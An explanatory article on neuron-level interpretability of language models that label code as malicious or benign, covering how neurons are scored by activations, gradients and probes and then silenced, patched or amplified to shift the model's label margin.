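# Changing how language models classify code by amplifying or silencing individual neurons

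## How a language model labels code, and what a neuron is

Language models can label code as harmful or harmless, and researchers want to know which components in a model produce the label. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, found that amplifying some neurons and suppressing others could make a model more accurate at detecting malicious code. Swapping which neurons were amplified and which were suppressed pushed the model toward giving all code the same label.

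A neuron here is one of the hundreds of thousands of numbers that the network computes again for every fragment of text. Anyone with access to the model's weights can overwrite that number while the computation runs. The effect on the label depends on where the number occurs in the computation that leads from the code to the label.

### From code to label

Suppose a researcher pastes a Python file into a prompt, asks whether it is malicious and requests a one-word answer. The software first breaks the text into small units called tokens and gives each a unique integer, as the review *Exploring LLMs for Malware Detection* (2024) explains. A token might be a whole keyword such as "import", part of a variable name or a run of spaces.

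The model then looks up a vector for each integer, a list of numbers learned in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the representation that the model updates as it processes the token. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the rest of the network as a series of units that detect certain directions in this vector and add other vectors to it.

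The network is a stack of layers, each made up of an attention block and a feed-forward network. For each token, the attention block computes a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it, then adds the mix to the token's vector. This is how a suspicious call on line 40 can affect the vector of the last word of the prompt. Tokens receive no information from later tokens, so the vectors of a question or instruction can contain information about the code only if that text comes after the code.

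The feed-forward layer, also called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position, and adds the result to the running representation. The neurons are inside this layer.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix and obtains a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula (the softmax) turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. A classification experiment needs only two of them, the scores of the two label words, and their difference is the label margin:

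m = logit("malicious") − logit("benign")

If the logit for "malicious" is 14.2 and the logit for "benign" is 12.9, the margin is 1.3 and the model answers "malicious". Considering only those two words, the probability of "malicious" is about 79%. A negative margin would mean "benign". Some papers instead subtract the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's, so that a positive margin means a correct answer whatever the label. Yavuz (2026) does this for factual questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, scoring only the first token of answers that have several. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the gap between the correct option and the highest-scoring wrong one on medical multiple-choice questions.

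The margin is useful mainly because it shows changes that the written answer hides. An intervention that lowers the margin from 4.0 to 0.5 has had a large effect, but the label stays the same. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, gave five open models pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. The models wrote the same word for both functions in 72–97% of cases, yet the probability of YES against NO still differed within the pair. With no worked examples in the prompt, however, the vulnerable function got the higher score in only 34–50% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

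The margin also reflects habits unrelated to the code, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that assess cognitive impairment from speech. They ran every item with the two options in both orders and averaged the scores, so that a constant preference for one option letter cancels out.

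### The number that counts as a neuron

Most current models use a gated feed-forward layer. For a token with vector x (after a rescaling step) it computes

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The three W's are weight matrices, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. For the neuron with index i, the layer multiplies x by row i of W_gate to get a number g, and by row i of W_up to get a number u. The neuron's activation is then

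a = σ(g) · u

The layer multiplies neuron i's activation, a, by column i of W_down, a vector as long as x, and sums these products over all its neurons. The column therefore sets the direction in which the neuron can change the running representation, and the activation sets the size and sign of the change. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, and computes a new activation for each of them at every token.

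A neuron's activation can be positive or negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the function σ is SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. (Gemma-2-2B uses a similar function, GELU.) If g = 3 and u = −2, SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the running representation. Doubling the activation gives −11.4, which subtracts twice as much. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, the same gated neuron can add its vector in one context and subtract it in another. Amplifying it can therefore strengthen either effect, unlike turning up a detector that is only on or off. The older design in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) passes a single weighted sum through σ and has no second factor to flip the sign.

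Papers differ in what they call a neuron. Yavuz uses the product a, as do *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025). Zhao and colleagues record and edit the gate output σ(g) alone. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* defines a neuron as a column of W_down, a set of weights that doesn't change with the input.

For some interventions, it doesn't matter whether a neuron's activation is defined as σ(g) or as the product of σ(g) and u. Because u is a multiplier, setting σ(g) to zero also sets the product to zero, and doubling σ(g) doubles the product. The choice matters more when researchers select neurons by how often they fire. Under the definition of Zhao and colleagues, a neuron with a positive gate output counts as active even when u is negative and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. The choice also matters when a researcher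 replaces an activation with its average or with a value from another input. Overwriting σ(g) leaves the current input's u in place, while overwriting the product replaces the effect of both. The product is the better default because it is the last single number before the neuron's contribution is combined with those of the other neurons.

### Malicious packages and vulnerable functions

Experiments on code mostly use one of two tasks. One is malicious-package detection, in which the model decides whether a software package is meant to do harm. The packages usually come from PyPI, the public repository where Python programmers get libraries. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) describes a package called 10Cent10, which replaces the normal installation command with its own. When a victim installs it, the code connects to a remote machine and gives the attacker an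 interactive shell.

Labels for this task come from collections such as pypi-malregistry, which contains packages that analysts flagged and examined and PyPI removed. The registry had passed 10,000 packages by June 2026. Its labels apply to whole packages, but most of the code in a malicious package can be harmless. In a random sample of 370 packages, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues found that 6,413 of 90,527 lines, or 7.1%, were malicious. The packages averaged 1.05 malicious files each, so an experimenter who shows the model one file per package has to choose a malicious file for the label to be correct.

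Vulnerability detection looks for unintended flaws, such as code that writes past the end of a block of memory. The labels usually come from security fixes. When developers publish one, dataset builders label the old version of each changed function vulnerable and the new version safe. But a fix often also changes functions that were not vulnerable, and their old versions are then mislabeled. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) report in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that only 25–60% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct in four datasets built this way. For their own dataset, PrimeVul, they used stricter rules, such as accepting a function if it was the only one the fix changed, and manual checks found 86–92% of these labels correct.

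The tasks also differ in how much the two classes have in common. A malicious package and a benign one are different programs, but a vulnerable function and its repaired version may differ by a single line, and models tend to give both the same verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on such pairs, and 64 of them gave matching answers more often than they would have if the two verdicts were independent. This does not prove that language models cannot find vulnerabilities, since Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, cite work in which models discovered previously unknown flaws in real systems on their own. Neuron experiments use a much narrower task, a quick verdict on an isolated function.

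Many of the models in this field are general instruction-tuned models, which learned from text of all kinds, not only code, and then had further training to follow requests. All three models in the study by Dao and colleagues are of this type. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested eleven general models and two specialised for code. Some studies of "code models" also include general ones. The eight that Melo and colleagues describe this way include two general Qwen2.5 models, and *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) uses the general Llama-3.1-8B beside a code-specialised Qwen. In a general model, a neuron that affects the malware verdict may also contribute to other tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions or processing English.

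### Scoring the answers

Imagine that a model labels 100 malicious and 100 benign packages as follows.

| | Model answers "malicious" | Model answers "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages | 90 | 10 |
| Benign packages | 40 | 60 |

Recall is the share of a class that the model gets right. Here it is 90% on malicious code and 60% on benign code. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. Accuracy alone doesn't show the false alarms, which are a problem in practice. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues found that models caught most malicious packages but also frequently flagged safe ones.

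Accuracy is less informative when one class outnumbers the other. Their detection test used 10 malicious and 93 benign files, so a program that always answered "benign" would have scored 90%. The popular F1 score, which combines recall on the harmful class with the share of alarms that are justified, can instead reward flagging everything, which earns 0.67 on a balanced set. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that a quarter of their 61 smaller open models flagged both functions in more than 80% of pairs. Any experiment that may push a model toward one answer therefore has to report recall on each class.

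Recall and accuracy depend on the classification threshold, which is a label margin of zero, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sample has a higher margin than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

If three malicious files have margins of 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5, and three benign files have margins of 1.0, −0.5 and −1.0, the malicious file scores higher in eight of the nine malicious-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The model labels five of the six files correctly. Adding 2 to every margin makes all six positive, so the model labels every file malicious and accuracy drops to 50%. The AUROC is still 0.89 because the order of the files has not changed.

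### Watching a neuron and changing it

Suppose a researcher records activations over thousands of packages and finds a neuron that is far more active on the malicious ones. The neuron may help to detect malware, or it may respond to some other difference between malicious and benign packages. In the data of Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, the median malicious package had 36 lines, against 288 in the pool from which they drew benign ones, and they had to pick out short benign packages to narrow the gap. The most common sign of malice that Ryan, Ifti and colleagues catalogued was error suppression, code that discards error messages, which many harmless programs also contain. A neuron that responds to short files or discarded errors would also be more active on the malicious packages.

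Even a neuron that tracks whether code is malicious may have no influence on the answer. Later layers may not use the direction it writes to, or other neurons may supply the same information.

Changing the neuron addresses the first difficulty. The researcher runs the same file through the same model twice and alters only the chosen activation the second time. Because the file is identical, neither its length nor anything else about the code can explain a difference in the margin between the two runs. If the margin does not change, the answer did not depend on the neuron, at least under that particular change. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) applied this method to vulnerable C and C++ functions. They picked neurons by the difference in average activation between vulnerable and safe code, then set those neurons to zero to see whether detection got worse.

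In experiments outside code, the two kinds of evidence often conflict. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examines neurons that seem specific to one human language and reports that ranking them by how strongly they fire gives a different order from ranking them by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes neurons selective for the "agent" of a sentence, the one who performs the action. Removing them hurt performance on that role in two small models and improved it in two larger ones, by 14.4% in the largest. The models had further training after the removal, so some of the improvement may come from the network reorganising itself.

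Speech experiments by Zhao and colleagues give the clearest count of how often neurons that fire differently for two classes also have a special influence on the model's decision. The researchers chose 24 sets of neurons solely by how differently the neurons fired for healthy and impaired speakers. They then compared the effect of silencing each set with that of silencing random sets of the same size from the same layers. Seven of the 24 sets shifted the model's decision significantly more than the random sets did. The experiments did not demonstrate any special influence for the other 17, despite their marked differences in firing.

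## Finding the neurons to change

Silencing each of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons separately on 100 files would take about 46 million runs, and testing combinations of them would take far more. Researchers therefore rank the neurons by a score that takes less computation and intervene only on those at the top. The top neurons differ from score to score, so the choice of score affects which neurons are tested.

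### Differences in average activation

The simplest score needs only recordings. The researcher runs the model on vulnerable code and on safe code, averages each neuron's activation over each class, and subtracts:

S = (mean activation on vulnerable code) − (mean activation on safe code)

If a neuron's activations are 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 on three vulnerable functions and 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0 on three safe ones, the averages are 2.0 and 0.5, and their difference, S, is 1.5. Al Atiiq and colleagues ranked the neurons in four layers of Gemma-2-2b by S and kept the 20 with the highest positive scores.

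Before averaging over a class of files, the researcher must reduce each neuron's activations across a file's tokens to a single number. Averaging over the tokens dilutes the signal from a neuron that responds only to a few harmful lines. Using only the activation at the last token avoids this, but a neuron that responded to a suspicious call in the middle of the file may be inactive by then.

Raw differences also favour neurons with large activations. Suppose a second neuron has activations of 40, 10 and 25 on the vulnerable functions and 30, 5 and 31 on the safe ones. Its S is 3, twice the first neuron's score, although its values for the two classes overlap almost completely. Dividing S by the spread of the values corrects this. Keeping only positive scores would exclude a neuron that averages −3 on vulnerable code and 0 on safe code, yet a large negative activation can affect the answer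 as much as a positive one. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, rank neurons by the absolute difference, which avoids this exclusion.

Averages can also miss a neuron that is either very high or very low on malicious code and moderate on benign code. Information gain can detect this pattern. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses it to score the outputs of attention heads rather than feed-forward neurons. The paper sorts each output's values into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label. This calculation doesn't use the model's answer, so the ranking can differ from one made by silencing the same units.

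All scores based only on activations have this weakness, and it can be severe. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) examines neurons whose activity reveals when a model is giving a false medical answer. A neuron's accuracy at detecting false answers did not predict how much changing it affected correctness. Amplifying neurons had an estimated effect of 0.0037, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. These experiments changed neurons in one layer at a time, so a coordinated change across several layers might still work.

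### Gradient attribution

Gradient attribution brings the model's output into the score. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which the label margin m changes as the neuron's activation a changes, while the input stays the same. Multiplying it by the activation gives an estimate of what the neuron contributes:

contribution ≈ a · ∂m/∂a

If a neuron's activation is 3 and each additional unit of activation raises the margin by 0.2 (the gradient), the neuron's contribution is 0.6, and silencing it should lower the margin by about 0.6. A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every neuron.

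When the target is the margin for "malicious" over "benign", a neuron is facilitating if the product of its activation and gradient is positive, and inhibiting if the product is negative. The activation's sign alone isn't enough to tell them apart. For example, a neuron with an activation of −5.7 and a gradient of −0.1 contributes +0.57, because it subtracts a vector that would lower the margin if added.

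This estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the neuron's activation falls to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple counterexample, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

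Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual value. They designed it for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, apply it to feed-forward neurons, with zero as the baseline:

IG = (a / n) · [s(a/n) + s(2a/n) + … + s(a)]

Here n is the number of steps, which Li and colleagues set to 16, and s(z) is the gradient when the researcher overwrites the activation with z. Consider an invented neuron with an activation of 4 whose effect on the margin levels off and then reverses:

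| Activation | Label margin | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 (actual value) | 2.1 | −0.4 |

The simple estimate is 4 × (−0.4) = −1.6, which marks the neuron as inhibiting. Integrated gradients with four steps gives (4/4) × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.0 − 0.4) = 0.8, which marks it as facilitating. Sixteen steps give 1.4, and as the number of steps grows, the result approaches 1.6, the margin at 4 minus the margin at 0.

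The two methods disagree because they describe different changes. Slightly raising this neuron's activation would lower the margin, and so would silencing it. If a researcher picked the neuron because silencing it lowers the margin, and then amplified it to raise the margin, the margin would fall instead.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the actual values and the output at the baseline. When a researcher scales down only one neuron, that difference is exactly the effect of silencing it, so the two methods agree. Silencing takes a single extra run, though, instead of 16. Integrated gradients saves work only when the researcher scales many neurons down together, such as a whole layer, and gets a score for each from the same runs.

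In that case only the total has to be right. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3. As both shrink to zero in proportion, the first is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. Yet setting only the second to zero would also reduce the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a neuron can get a score of zero even though silencing it would change the model's classification.

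*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for analysing language models, can do these calculations for individual neurons, using either a plain or an integrated gradient method. Its neuron-level test on a small Llama model uses 256 examples to score the neurons and another 256 to evaluate the selection. The second set is important because, among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will score highly on the first set by luck.

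### Scoring one label against the other

The gradient measures the change in a chosen output, called the target. If the target is the probability of the correct answer among all the tokens in the vocabulary, the gradient can pick out the wrong neurons.

Suppose that for a malicious file the model gives "malicious" a probability of 5%, "benign" 4%, and other words the remaining 91%, perhaps because it tends to begin with a full sentence. A neuron that makes one-word answers more likely might raise the probabilities of the two labels to 40% and 32%. The correct label is now eight times as probable, so the neuron gets a high score. But "malicious" is still 1.25 times as probable as "benign", so the label margin is unchanged.

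Li and colleagues compared their method, NeuronLLM, with an earlier one called QRNCA on 300 questions about whether a name referred to a person, an organisation or something else. QRNCA scores the correct option against the whole vocabulary. Amplifying the neurons that QRNCA chose raised the probability of the correct option by 139% on average, but it also raised the probabilities of the wrong options by 106%. Silencing those neurons lowered the probabilities of all four options in 272 of the 300 questions.

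NeuronLLM scores the correct option against only the three wrong ones. Amplifying its facilitating neurons raised the correct option by 155% and lowered the wrong ones by 23%. Silencing them made the correct option less probable in 284 questions, but in 81 of these all three wrong options became less probable too. A contrastive target like this one doesn't favor neurons for raising every option, but it can still select neurons that both raise every option and separate the correct one from the rest.

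With two labels, the contrastive target can be the label margin or the probability of one label, computed over those two labels alone. The two targets weight files differently. Raising the margin by 0.1 increases the probability by about 2.5 percentage points when the margin is 0, but by only about 0.025 points when it is 6. A ranking based on the probability therefore depends mostly on files with margins near 0, while a ranking based on the margin gives the same weight to files with margins far from 0.

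### Helping accuracy or favouring "malicious"

Even with a contrastive target, a "facilitating" neuron can mean one that pushes the model toward the correct label or one that pushes it toward "malicious" whatever the file contains. The table shows the average contributions of three invented neurons to the margin for "malicious" over "benign". The last column reverses the sign for benign files, where a lower margin is better, and is calculated for equal numbers of malicious and benign files.

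| Neuron | On malicious files | On benign files | Average push toward "malicious" | Average push toward the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| C | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Neuron A only pushes the model toward answering "malicious", whatever the code. Amplifying it would catch more malware but also raise more false alarms, without separating the classes any better. Neuron B separates the classes without favouring either label, and neuron C partly separates them while also pushing somewhat toward "malicious". Ranking the neurons by how much they push toward "malicious" gives the order A, C, B, and ranking them by how much they push toward the correct label reverses that order.

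The mix of files can hide the distinction. If the researcher scores neurons only on malicious files, the correct label is always "malicious", and A scores higher than B on both measures. Even with 80% malicious files, A's average push toward the correct label is 0.48, almost equal to B's 0.5. Using equal numbers of malicious and benign files removes A's advantage, provided that the score measures the push toward the correct label. Dao and colleagues used such a split, with 1,500 packages of each class. Reporting each neuron's contribution separately for the two classes would show the difference even when the classes are unequal.

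Li and colleagues define "good" and "bad" neurons by the correct answer. They add up each neuron's scores over three orderings of the options to offset any preference the model has for a particular letter. In a malware test, reordering the options would not remove a preference for the word "malicious".

### Ranking neurons with a probe

*Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was the first neuron-level study of code models. It trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Its main ranking ordered neurons by the size of their weights in the probe, rather than by class averages or gradients. The study covered seven small models, including CodeBERT, and four tasks, including finding defective functions. Its "neurons" were the entries of the vectors that pass between layers, 9,984 per model, not the hidden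 units of the feed-forward layers.

The probes needed very few neurons. On defect detection, a probe that used 79 of CodeBERT's neurons was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a probe that used all 9,984. Across models and tasks, Sharma and colleagues could leave out more than 95% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, and several different subsets worked about equally well. They withheld these neurons from the probe but did not silence them inside the model, so the result concerns where a classifier can find information. If many sets of neurons carry the same information, silencing the top-ranked set may leave the model's answer unchanged.

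A probe can also succeed by memorising. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in a task where the probe named the type of each token in Java code. They gave each distinct token a random label and trained the probe to predict it. The probe still reached 77% accuracy on CodeBERT's activations, because the same tokens recurred in the test data. After they removed the most predictable tokens, such as brackets and equals signs, accuracy fell to 15% on the random labels and from 99% to 86% on the true ones.

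Antverg and Belinkov had already shown that such accuracy figures depend on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. They looked for neurons in multilingual BERT, an older language model, that carry grammatical properties such as tense and gender. They tested two probes, each on neurons chosen by several rankings, including random and reversed ones. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with neurons from its own ranking. High accuracy may therefore reflect a capable probe working with badly chosen neurons.

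Antverg and Belinkov then tested the rankings by changing the neurons, for example by shifting their values toward the average for a different tense, and counted how often the model predicted the same verb in the wrong tense. For English tense in an early layer, this happened in 38% of predictions with 30 neurons ranked by difference in averages. One of the probe-based rankings reached only 26%, with 150 neurons. Yet the difference in averages had usually done worse than the probe-based rankings when judged by probe accuracy. A researcher who selects malware neurons with a probe should therefore check the ranking with a different probe and compare it with reversed and random orders, but should still expect a different result when changing the neurons.

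Probes for harmful content may also rely on superficial patterns. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues studied probes that separate malicious from harmless chatbot requests, and found that the probes relied on such patterns and performed poorly on new kinds of input. The study did not use code, but a malware probe could similarly learn to recognise short files, and its weights would then select neurons that respond to length.

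### Neurons for particular programming languages

Scores that include the gradient did better in a direct comparison on code. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* searches for neurons specific to one programming language in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers first tried LAPE (language activation probability entropy), a method for human languages that looks for neurons that are active mainly in one language. They silenced the neurons it selected in Llama and measured how many programming problems the model could solve within three attempts.

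The results did not match the neurons' labels. Silencing the "Python" neurons reduced the success rate by 7.7% in Python and by 36.4% in JavaScript, while silencing the "JavaScript" neurons improved the JavaScript success rate by 15.2%. The researchers attribute these results to the features that programming languages share, including loops, operators and variable names, which make it hard to measure how exclusively a neuron responds to one language.

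They replaced LAPE with a programming language specialisation (PLS) score, which averages the following product over code in a given language:

PLS = mean of |a| · |∂L/∂a|

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the code's tokens. The researchers counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and they kept the top 1% of the ranking. They included units in the attention blocks as well as feed-forward neurons.

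Silencing the 4,656 Python neurons that PLS selected in Llama cut Python success from 46.3% to 7.9%, while silencing the same number of random neurons cut it to 37.8%. For Go, silencing 315 PLS neurons reduced success by 88%, while silencing 1,260 LAPE neurons reduced it by 2.6%, so the number of neurons cannot explain the larger effect of PLS. The PLS neurons were not always specific to one language, as silencing the Python set also cut JavaScript success by 78%.

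A selection method has to exclude neurons that contribute to almost everything a model does. *RACE* (2026) selects neurons for code and for mathematics. Without a filter for widely used neurons, silencing ten or more per layer severely damaged the model's output in general. Comparing the candidates with reference data from other domains and discarding the shared ones limited the damage. For a malware experiment, the reference data could be unrelated questions with one-word answers, to exclude neurons that affect one-word answers in general.

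PLS uses absolute values, so a neuron that improves the model's predictions can get the same score as one that worsens them. It can find neurons to which the output is sensitive, but choosing which to amplify and which to silence also requires the sign of each neuron's effect.

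## Amplifying, silencing and replacing activations

A ranking is only a prediction of what each neuron does. To test it, a researcher reruns the model with a hook, a short piece of code attached to the chosen layer. The hook overwrites the selected activations just before the layer multiplies them by W_down, and the model continues from the new values. The weights don't change, so removing the hook restores the original model.

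When the hook replaces a neuron's activation a with a new value a′, the running representation changes by

(a′ − a) · w

where w is the neuron's column of W_down. The various interventions are different choices of a′.

### Choosing the new value

The neuron from the gradient example has an activation of 3 on a malicious file and raises the label margin by 0.2 per unit of activation. Suppose its average activation over a mixed set of files is 2.5 and its effect stays proportional to its activation.

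| Operation | Source of the new value | New activation | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | −0.60 |
| Mean ablation | Average over a reference set of files | 2.5 | −0.10 |
| Resampling | Another file, drawn at random | 2.8 | −0.04 |
| Activation patching | A file chosen for the purpose, here a harmless one | 2.1 | −0.18 |
| Amplification | Twice the neuron's own value | 6.0 | +0.60 |

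The activation of 3 is the neuron's average of 2.5 plus 0.5 that is specific to this file. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the 0.5. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws this distinction for attention heads. Doubling the activation adds another 3, and five-sixths of that is the neuron's average.

A neuron's average activation depends on the reference set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation and resampling delete the information that varies across that set and keep whatever is constant. If the set contains malicious and benign files, all presented with the same prompt, the neuron keeps its usual response to Python code and to the request for a one-word answer. A badly chosen set can leave the class information in place. For example, if a neuron averages 4 on malicious files and 1 on benign ones, replacing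 its activation with the malicious average would hardly change its activation on malicious files, and later layers would receive a value typical of malicious files when the model processes benign ones.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation and resampling can also give different results from the same reference set, because mean ablation averages the activations while resampling averages their effects. The invented neuron whose effect levels off and reverses gave a margin of 0.5 at an activation of 0, and 2.1 at both 2 and 4. If half the reference files produce 0 and half produce 4, mean ablation sets the activation to 2, which none of the files produces, and the margin is 2.1. Resampling sets it to 0 or 4, and the margin averages 1.3.

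To patch activations, a researcher runs the model on a source input and saves its activations, then runs the model on a second input and overwrites the selected activations with the saved ones. The choice of inputs determines what the experiment tests. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the first prompt locates those that handle the language. In vulnerability detection, a researcher can pair a vulnerable function with its repaired version. A malicious package has no harmless counterpart, and two packages rarely have the same number of tokens, so a researcher can align them only at fixed points such as the end of the prompt.

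The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying benign values into a run on malicious code tests whether the original values are necessary for the answer "malicious", while copying malicious values into a run on benign code tests whether those values are sufficient for it. If either of two neurons is sufficient by itself, replacing one neuron's value in the malicious run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other neuron still produces it, but copying one neuron's malicious value into the benign run changes the answer to "malicious".

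Patching can insert a specific wrong answer as well as remove the right one. Yavuz asked Qwen3-1.7B who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and it answered "Scar". He then copied in the values of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, and the answer changed to "Simba". Across similar questions in three small models, patching raised the inserted answer's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. Zero ablation of separately chosen groups of 12 neurons lowered the right answer's score by 5.4 but raised the alternative's by only 2.7.

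### Why zero can be an unusual value

Zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero, is the simplest way to silence it in code, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for most components of a network. Some neurons' activations never come near zero. In one set of neurons that Yavuz studied, activations typically had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from the neuron's own average by only 0.12. Zero was therefore about 20 times further from the average than a typical activation was, which helps to explain why zero ablation and resampling gave different results for these neurons.

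Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from replacing an activation. Deletion is the loss of information that the activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one, or give them a combination of values that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm to the model's output. For the median component of the small model GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to supply a name, this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. None of these replacements carries information about the current input, so the extra damage from zero, the mean and resampling came from spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward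 layers, and the proportions may differ for single neurons.

Setting a neuron to zero sometimes works as well as setting it to its average, or better. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. If a neuron is inactive on most files, its average is close to zero, so the two methods differ little. A researcher can check whether the choice matters by looking at the recorded activations, or by running the experiment both ways, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does with zero and mean ablation.

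### Multiplying an activation

Amplifying and silencing a neuron both mean multiplying its activation by a factor. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons linked to false answers, uses factors from 0 to 3. A factor of 0 silences the neuron, which is called zero ablation, while 1 leaves the activation unchanged and 2 doubles it. The neuron's contribution to its layer's output is proportional to the factor.

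Multiplying an activation by a positive factor preserves its sign, so doubling a negative activation makes it more negative. Researchers usually want this, because it strengthens the effect the neuron already has on the file. Adding a fixed amount, such as 3, to an activation of −5.7 would instead move it to −2.7 and weaken that effect. Reversing the sign is a more drastic change. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that, in neurons important for grammar, flipping negative values to positive harmed the model more than removing them did.

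Doubling also has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero. Amplification only scales up a value the model has already computed for this file, while patching can replace it with a value from another file.

### Where in the prompt to intervene

Changing 100 neurons at every token of a 1,500-token prompt overwrites 150,000 numbers, compared with 100 if they are changed only at the last token. Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in BERT, a model that fills in a missing word, at the position of the missing word.

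Changing a neuron's activation only at the last token does not change its activations at earlier tokens. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 responds to a suspicious network call on line 40, and attention in layer 15 copies the result to the end of the prompt. Silencing the neuron only at the last token leaves that signal intact. Silencing it at every token removes the signal, but also removes its effects on the model's processing of the other lines and the instructions. Multiplying a neuron's activation by the same factor at every token is equivalent to multiplying its column of W_down by that factor, so an experimenter can make the change permanent by editing the weights.

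### A worked example with two neurons

In a hypothetical example, the rest of the network gives a malicious file a margin of +0.1 for "malicious" over "benign". A facilitating neuron adds 1.0 and an inhibiting neuron subtracts 0.6, so the total margin is +0.5 and the model classifies the file as "malicious".

| Facilitating neuron | Inhibiting neuron | Sum | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
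| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.6 | +0.5 | malicious |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 0.1 + 2.0 − 0.6 | +1.5 | malicious |
| Unchanged | Silenced | 0.1 + 1.0 − 0 | +1.1 | malicious |
| Doubled | Silenced | 0.1 + 2.0 − 0 | +2.1 | malicious |
| Silenced | Unchanged | 0.1 + 0 − 0.6 | −0.5 | benign |
| Unchanged | Doubled | 0.1 + 1.0 − 1.2 | −0.1 | benign |
| Silenced | Doubled | 0.1 + 0 − 1.2 | −1.1 | benign |

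Doubling the facilitating neuron's activation and silencing the inhibiting neuron raises the margin by 1.6 and increases the probability of "malicious" from 62% to 89%. The reverse intervention lowers the margin by 1.6, which reduces the probability from 62% to 25% and flips the label. These probabilities are calculated over only the two label words.

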